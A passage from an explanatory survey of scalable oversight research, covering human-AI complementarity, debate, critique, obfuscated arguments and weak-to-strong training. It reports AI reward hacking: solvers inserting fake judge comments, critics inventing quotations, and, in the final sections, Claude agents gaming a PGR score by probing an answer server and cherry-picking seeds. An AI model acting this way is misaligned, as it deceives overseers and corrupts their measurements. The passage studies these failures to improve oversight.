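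People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing the right answer when either side had it could add no more than about 9 points to the model's accuracy. The researchers tried choosing between the two answers by comparing how confident each side was, but this added only 0.4 points, far too little to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

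On questions where the model was unsure, seeing its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. But people had mostly learned to agree with the model, since their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where it was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

In another form of help, the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to a person. This worked well for questions about long stories but did not help detect deception. When the conversation was about gardening, the model wrote subquestions about gardening, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Whenever a model breaks down the overseer's task, the overseer may never get to consider the question that matters.

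In the second experiment, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting lies and unsafe plans. Here the ability gap was small. Votes among three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and about 63% for Google's Gemini. Always choosing the correct answer when the people and Sonnet disagreed would have scored 78.0%.

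People's errors overlapped less with each model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. A person's judgement therefore added more new information than a second model's, which is a good argument for keeping people involved. Problems arose when people received help. Sonnet offered them three possible answers with reasons, while Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers itself.

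| Help from the model | Accuracy where that model was wrong | Accuracy where that model was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Question split into parts by Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. In the last column alone, Gemini's help appears to have improved oversight slightly. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

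Sonnet's help failed even though the researchers had tried to prevent blind deference by showing the three answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. On a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have been right a third of the time. People couldn't have known which answer Sonnet ranked first, so either its mistakes were persuasive in themselves or people were inclined to make the same ones.

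Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, which don't establish that the help caused the drop in corrections. On two of the eight sets of tasks, the models had web search when they answered alone but not when they helped people, so the help may have been worse than the models' own scores suggest. But the pattern matches the results from Xu and colleagues, who used a different model. Both teams used people without specialist training, and experts might be better at resisting bad suggestions.

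### Help that leaves out the verdict

If people defer to a model's answer, one remedy is to hide it from them. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. This approach could work even for answers people couldn't have produced themselves, provided they can understand the evidence.

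Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. This may not be enough. In both 2025 studies, participants recorded an estimate first and still moved strongly towards the model's answer. But most had little idea of the right answer to begin with, and people with firmer opinions might keep them.

The first 2025 study offers a more promising sign. Half of the participants read a case for each of the two answers before they questioned the model. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, though the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant. But they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong, with no sign that they made more mistakes on the rest. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both cases is similar to debate, where a judge hears the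 best case against an answer as well as the case for it.

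## Do debate and critique help a weaker judge find the truth?

In debate, the judge hears two AIs argue for opposing answers. Debate has clearly helped judges when the debaters could quote evidence the judge had not seen. When the judge could already see all the relevant evidence, the results have varied by model, and a single critique has worked about as well as a full debate. Debate can also stop a model from learning to exploit its judge during training, although the critic may learn to do so instead.

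### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can easily assess the last point.

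Each debater attacks the weakest part of the other's case, so the debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out thousands of others. A debater who opens with a bad answer gives the opponent something to expose, so if exposing a lie is easier than defending it, the best strategy is to start with the truth. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

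Irving and colleagues also proved that if both sides argue perfectly, a debate lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. This includes working out who would win a Go game with a limited number of turns. The class is much larger than the set of problems whose answers are quick to check, which the same judge can confirm with one AI and no debate. Real debaters make mistakes and human judges have biases, so the researchers saw a need for experiments to test whether debate works with people.

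Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any. The researchers note that debate works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie.

### A debate about a story the judge has not read

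Later experiments used quotations in place of pixels. In one from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science fiction story from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument, but not the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the story.

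One question asked who Teena was. Both answers described her as a friend and neighbour who goes hiking with a boy called Eddie. According to the right answer, they look for radioactive minerals, find none and have lunch. According to the wrong one, Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike.

The debater for the wrong answer quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. The quotation was genuine, and a judge who heard only this side might well have accepted it. But the opponent replied that Eddie says this over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The first debater then shifted to the vaguer claim that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence and gave the dinner as a reason.

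A verified quotation can still mislead the judge. In another debate, the question was what a character named Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and another character describe their jobs to each other, and the dishonest debater attributed the other character's lines to Paul. The program could confirm that the words were in the story, but not who spoke them. The honest debater kept repeating one line instead of quoting enough of the conversation to identify the speaker, and the judge leaned towards the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that wrong verdicts were most often caused by poor arguments from the honest debater, usually badly chosen quotations.

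### The experiments from 2022 to 2024

The earliest tests with QuALITY found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one human-written argument for each of two answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges had five minutes per judgement and could look through the story. They chose the right answer slightly less often with the arguments than with only quotations from the story, though the difference was not statistically significant.

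In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from the judge and recruited better debaters. Most of their 19 participants belonged to a university debating team. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges did significantly better with debate, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

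The researchers also scored each judge by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who immediately says 50% scores −1. One who is 95% sure and wrong scores about −4.3, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancy with people. By this measure, consultancy left judges worse off than a coin toss, although they were right 74% of the time.

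When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant did so. When GPT-4 argued alone for a right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by having a model write 16 versions of each argument and choosing the most persuasive. They also tested language models as judges.

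| Experiment | Judge | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People with five minutes and the story | People | 72.2% | – | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | People without the story | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | People without the story | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | People without the story | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
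| Khan and colleagues | Language model without the story | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Choosing more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In debate, persuasion helped both sides, but it helped the honest side more. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports the same pattern for debate using a different technique, evolving debating instructions over 15 generations. The paper calls this relatively weak evidence about what would happen if both sides argued perfectly.

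*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also supports the finding about consultancy. It describes conversations in which a language model tried to change people's minds. People with little confidence in their answers were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of a truth. False arguments did relatively worse against people who were already confident of the truth, but 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

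*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

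### Why the results disagree

One reason is that the judges had different disadvantages. In the experiments by Michael and Khan, judges lacked information rather than skill, like the hurried readers in sandwiching experiments, so a single good quotation could settle the question. Parrish's judges could look for such quotations themselves. In mathematics or coding, the judge may see the whole problem and still not understand the solution, which is closer to the position of someone overseeing a superhuman model.

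This makes the QuALITY results weaker evidence than their accuracy suggests. Some of the gain comes from debaters finding relevant passages, and a good search tool might find them too. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

The comparison condition matters as well. A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is much less useful than most real advisers. In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant defended a wrong answer. Since their overall accuracy was 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If an adviser were honest 90% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, accuracy would be

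0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%

This is about as good as the 84% for debate. But the judge would still accept 40% of the adviser's lies, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts would often be rewarded for lying. So overall accuracy can be high because the adviser is mostly honest, even when the method does little to discourage lying.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make a similar complaint about the earlier debate experiments. To measure a judge's accuracy under consultancy, researchers have to decide how often the consultant will lie, and this decision affects the result. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that such experiments therefore don't generalise to other oversight methods.

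They illustrate the problem with a deliberately useless method, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose right answers, so the judge would be very accurate despite providing no oversight.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what an AI gains from arguing for the truth with what it gains from arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

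Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an AI has argued for it. These come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A difference of zero means that lying persuades the judge as often as honesty does, and a negative difference means that lying persuades the judge more often. The judge who believes everything has p_true = p_false = 1, so the difference is zero.

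The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the AIs arguing the case had a calculator, which the judge did not. They used a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2 and got these averages:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

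Debate did much better than consultancy but only slightly better than the judge alone. Letting the judge question a single adviser worked much worse than showing the judge one argument, so a conversation may give a dishonest adviser more chances to mislead. The experiment was small and used only one judge model. The researchers also told the AIs to lie, and a model with its own reasons for lying might do it better.

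### AI critics and invented faults

Critique takes less work than debate because a critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues, critiques written by models helped people find flaws, but the models also reported flaws that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise. Scaling up therefore helps oversight only if the improvement in critiques outweighs the added difficulty of finding flaws.

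Faults invented by a critic matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 9 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. A rater who trusts the critic will reject twice as many good programs as bad ones, while a rater who can check the critic's claims will discard the 18 false alarms.

Newer models still invent faults. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on only the text of scientific papers. The reviewers occasionally made confident, detailed criticisms of figures they had never received. Anyone with the paper could check such a criticism by looking at the figure, but a false criticism of a difficult proof would be much harder to check.

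*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker judge. One copy of a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the first model defended its solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it didn't choose.

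The researchers used a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the solution themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked the solution, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7 to +14 points | 99% → 98% |
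| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +16 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | No significant change | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | No significant change | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge kept checking the work. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the discussion instead of checking the work. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

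Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer incorrect solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. This is the most useful kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds changed few verdicts, so a single critique was nearly as good as a debate and used less compute. Irving and colleagues expected longer debates to help with harder problems, and these tasks may not have been hard enough to need them.

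Weak judges may also do better if the AIs cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI consultants work through their disagreements step by step and give the judge an agreed answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, this beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did about 3% worse for stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But cooperation loses the safeguard debate was meant to provide, because neither consultant has a reason to expose an error they share.

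### Training a model through debate

Most of these experiments measured whether a judge reached the right verdict. In training, the model also adapts to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate still helps when this happens. The researchers trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They based the rewards only on the judge's verdicts and held back the correct answers to measure what the model had really learned.

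In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued against the solution. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, or 0.25 in this example.

Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments made to look like remarks from the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge's rewards kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell.

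With the critic, the judge remained about as good at recognising right answers, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers. But the stability matters more than these two points, because without right answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

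But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning step and keeping its responses very short, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the stronger judge with a critic. So another round of debate can help in training, even though it added little to single verdicts in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

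Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They summarise a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which improved the solver's accuracy but also produced a critic that misled the judge with false criticisms. Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge can at least try to work out the answer. Debate training might work less well on questions of value or open-ended research, because the judge has fewer ways to check a persuasive argument.

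### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The judges of the QuALITY debates had no opinion about a story they hadn't read, but people often have opinions about real questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) therefore used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects and recorded what judges believed beforehand. For example, a judge might think that supersonic airliners never existed and then read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each of the 507 human participants saw only one debate or consultancy.

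| Method, with human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, votes weighted across several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant. But the debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its improvement may be a return towards average. Its final score was about 9 points above the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily arise by chance with roughly 100 people in each experiment. After debate, a single judge still did only modestly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but accuracy on these rose by only 8 points, which was far from statistically significant.

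Debate did not consistently help language models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy. These models knew far more about the subjects than the people did, so they had less to learn from the debaters and started with more correct answers that they could be persuaded to change.

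These results differ from those of the training experiment, where a weaker AI judge did benefit from debate. The experiments used different subject matter, models and formats, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer who wants to replace human judges with AI can't assume that a method that helps one will help the other.

### Arguments too long to refute

An honest debater can win only by showing the judge what is wrong with the other side's case. In a December 2020 forum post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Beth Barnes described how a debater can prevent this by supporting a false claim with an argument so long and complicated that neither side can find the error.

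Suppose a debater claims that a machine produces more energy than it uses and supports this with a 1,000-step calculation. The opponent knows that such a machine is impossible, so at least one step must be wrong, but can't tell which. Suppose also that only one step is wrong and the judge has time to check only one. If the opponent picks that step at random, the chance of finding the error is 1 in 1,000. Questioning the first debater may not help, because they may not know where the error is either.

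If the judge rejects every argument that is too long to check, a dishonest opponent can defeat a sound calculation of 1,000 steps just by insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge can't tell this debate from one in which the long argument really is flawed. This matters for plans to rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, and Elasky and colleagues point out that this safety argument needs an assumption about obfuscated arguments.

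In the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, the honest debater can always find the false half because it can count the primes in each half. For a huge range, this could take an impossible amount of computing. This is a weakness in the original theory, which allowed the honest side a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

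The same researchers tackled obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose an estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

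In the energy example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

So the estimator can doubt the conclusion without knowing where the error is, and the prover can't easily exploit this. Suppose the prover can challenge a step as underrated, gaining 1 minus the estimate if the step is right and losing the estimate if it is wrong. If it challenged all 1,000 steps, each estimated at 0.999, it would gain 0.001 on each of the 999 correct steps and lose 0.999 on the wrong one. A prover that doesn't know which step is wrong therefore gains nothing on average.

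A prover with a sound argument would gain only 0.001 on each step. The estimator's small doubts would still have cut confidence in the conclusion from 100% to 37%, and the prover could hardly show that any one of them was mistaken. The guarantee therefore applies only to claims with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes in the estimates. An honest prover would have to find an argument with fewer steps, or one with enough independent support that small doubts about each step don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Nobody knows how many of the claims people would want an advanced AI to defend have such arguments.

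## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model well?

Debate and critique are meant to improve the supervisor's judgments, while weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model to do better than its supervisor's flawed labels. In experiments the stronger model usually has done better, though how much better depends heavily on the task.

### A small model in place of people

Nobody can yet run the most important experiment, in which people train a system that surpasses them at almost everything. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small language model in place of people and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Because they needed no human participants, they could repeat the test cheaply with many pairs of models and on any task with known answers.

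Each test takes three training runs:

1. The researchers train the small model on right answers for half of a dataset and have it label the other half. Its accuracy on separate test questions is the weak result.
2. They train the large model on the small model's labels, errors included. Its accuracy on the test questions is the weak-to-strong result.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the right answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

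The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong result − weak result) / (strong ceiling − weak result)

If the three results are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The PGR is negative if the large model does worse than its supervisor.

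### Why the large model can do better than its labels

The large model is trained to match its supervisor's labels, so it could learn to copy the supervisor. A perfect copy would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped that the large model would instead infer the task from the labels, then apply what it had already learned.

How well a small model can train a large one should depend on the kind of errors in its labels. Suppose the task is to tell whether film reviews are favourable. If the small model mislabels 20% of reviews at random, "favourable or not" is still the simplest rule that fits most of the labels. But if the small model labels every sarcastic review as favourable, a large model that recognises sarcasm can learn to make the same mistake. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that the large model did better when its supervisor's errors were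 harder to imitate.

The large models did copy some of their supervisors' errors, since in many cases they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker, the large model's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. But larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

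### What the 2023 experiment found

The researchers used versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested these models on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | Share of the gap closed by plain training | What helped |
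|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About half, with GPT-4 and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | An added confidence term (up to nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences (10 to 20 points more) |

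Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real alignment training, because RLHF depends on it. It also gave the worst results. If the weak result were 60% and the ceiling 90%, closing 10% of the gap would bring the large model to only 63%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Combining the extra training with stopping at the best moment closed 30–40% of the gap in reward modelling. But the researchers found that moment by checking the large model against the right answers, which they call "cheating" because a developer without those answers could not do it.

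### How the confidence term works

The confidence term rewards the large model for being sure of its own answers, even where the labels disagree. In ordinary training, the large model learns to match the probability its supervisor gave. With the added term, it learns to match a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × large model's own verdict

The verdict is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and α is its weight. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance and the large model leans towards "yes". Plain training would pull the large model down to 30%. With α at 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest models, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so training strengthens the large model's answer instead. They started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so that the large model could first learn the task from the labels.

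This raised the typical share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest model. It did slightly worse than plain training when the model was not much larger than its supervisor.

The method also relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes". The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the threshold so that half of the large model's verdicts were "yes". Someone screening programs for rare malicious code could not assume an even split and would have to estimate the share, perhaps from the supervisor's flawed labels. The term strengthens the large model's mistakes along with its correct answers, so a model that starts with a confident misconception may become harder to correct.

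EleutherAI, a group that studies openly available models, repeated the language tests with a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervising a Llama model with 8 billion. The larger model outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to show a difference. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21, but its average effect was not statistically significant. The term also had little effect in the 2023 result for models this close in size.

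### Two ways the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the supervision of a superhuman model. Both could make their results too optimistic.

Future models may imitate human errors more readily. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a rater would say, so it may learn to give that answer instead of its best one. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models, so their resistance to copying errors may not carry over to models supervised by humans. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having schoolchildren aged about eight supervise the strongest available models.

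Experiments with related methods give some reason for concern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of drawing out a model's knowledge with no labels, or with labels only for much easier questions. They gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The methods became worse at identifying the right solution when the researchers added a remark that some character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. On statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods picked up political leaning more readily than truth, even when the prompt was about truth. None of these methods trains on a weak supervisor's labels, but they too work best when truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, and what a person would say could be more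 noticeable.

The second difference is that current large models have already read huge amounts of text by people who could answer questions like those in the tests, and perhaps close variants of the test questions themselves. The labels may only have had to bring out performance that the models had already seen. A superhuman model could not have read superhuman answers written by people, so it would have to develop some of its abilities in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, and those abilities may be harder to bring out.

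A small experiment with images suggests that prior exposure to answers isn't essential. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise two newer models that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. Trained on AlexNet's labels, the stronger of the two reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. People can recognise the categories, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can draw out abilities beyond human level.

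Pretraining does seem to matter, though. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical version of the problem and proved that weak labels can improve a model if pretraining has already brought it close enough to the solution. The improvement stops at a limit that depends on the supervisor's systematic error. If the same holds for real models, better training techniques could not fully make up for a bias that human raters share.

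Language models already do much better than people on a few tasks that still have reference answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used one such task, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answers did not depend on human judgement. Five people were right about 60% of the time. A model given 48 examples labelled by people did not reach its full ability, while one given correct answers scored 80%.

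Wen, Ankner and colleagues also reached 80% with no outside labels. Their method searches for a consistent set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. For example, the labels can't say that a man wrote both posts in a pair. The method fails on distinctions the model would not expect. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method identified the preferred poems no better than guessing would. A model may have a good general idea of helpfulness and still need people to tell it their less obvious preferences.

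### When the questions change

Most of these experiments test the large model on questions like those it trained on, but a reward model in real use would face many other kinds of conversation. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the data change, plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the strong model performing worse than its supervisors.

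*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for reward models. Each model was trained on one set of human preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested on other sets of the same kind. Success on the first set poorly predicted success on the others. In one case, a model trained with the confidence method had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its training dataset but did 0.39 percentage points worse than its supervisor on another dataset.

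The formula gave a PGR of 1,537.5% because the strong ceiling was less than a tenth of a percentage point above the weak result, and dividing a gain of just over one point by that gap produces a very large number. PGR is informative only when the gap is large enough to measure reliably, and even then the underlying accuracies matter.

Le and colleagues improved the results by penalising the large model when its internal state moved too far from where it was before training. On new datasets, models with plain weak-to-strong training fell an average of 6.37 points short of the ceiling, but weak supervision accounted for only 1.15 of those points. Models trained on the correct answers had much the same difficulty when the data changed.

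### Nine agents and one score

A program can calculate PGR, so AI agents can try to raise it without a person judging their work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which agents did this. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on the task of choosing the better of two chat responses. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

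Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. They chose their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They could also submit predictions to a server that held the right answers and returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

The comparison is uneven because the agents worked longer and started with the researchers' versions of the earlier methods. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in about 112 hours. But the agents' extra time was cheap, at $22 an hour, and it let them try many more ideas.

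Some of those ideas were sensible ways to get information without having the right answers. The full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method with a PGR of 0.93 that relied partly on swapping the order of the two responses. A model that gives response A an 80% chance of being better should still do so when A comes second. The method favoured changes to the model that made its answers both confident and consistent across the two orders.

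### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the large model always choose it. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and sorted them by which language model had probably written them, since some models' programs were right more often. These tricks give accurate answers, but they don't use the supervisor's labels or the large model's own knowledge, so they don't show how to supervise a stronger system.

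Other tricks exploited the server. Agents changed a single answer, submitted again and learned from the new score whether the change was right. They did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, with a weak result of 60% and a ceiling of 90%. Correcting one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.1/30, or about 0.003, a visible change in the score. Correcting five would add less than 0.02 to the PGR, but an agent could repeat the process for the whole test.

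Agents also exploited luck by training the same method many times with different random starting points, keeping the version with the best score and using it to train the next one. If 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.5, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.05, the best will score around 0.63.

Anthropic's researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they patched the tests, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study, has a separate evaluator keep the test data isolated.

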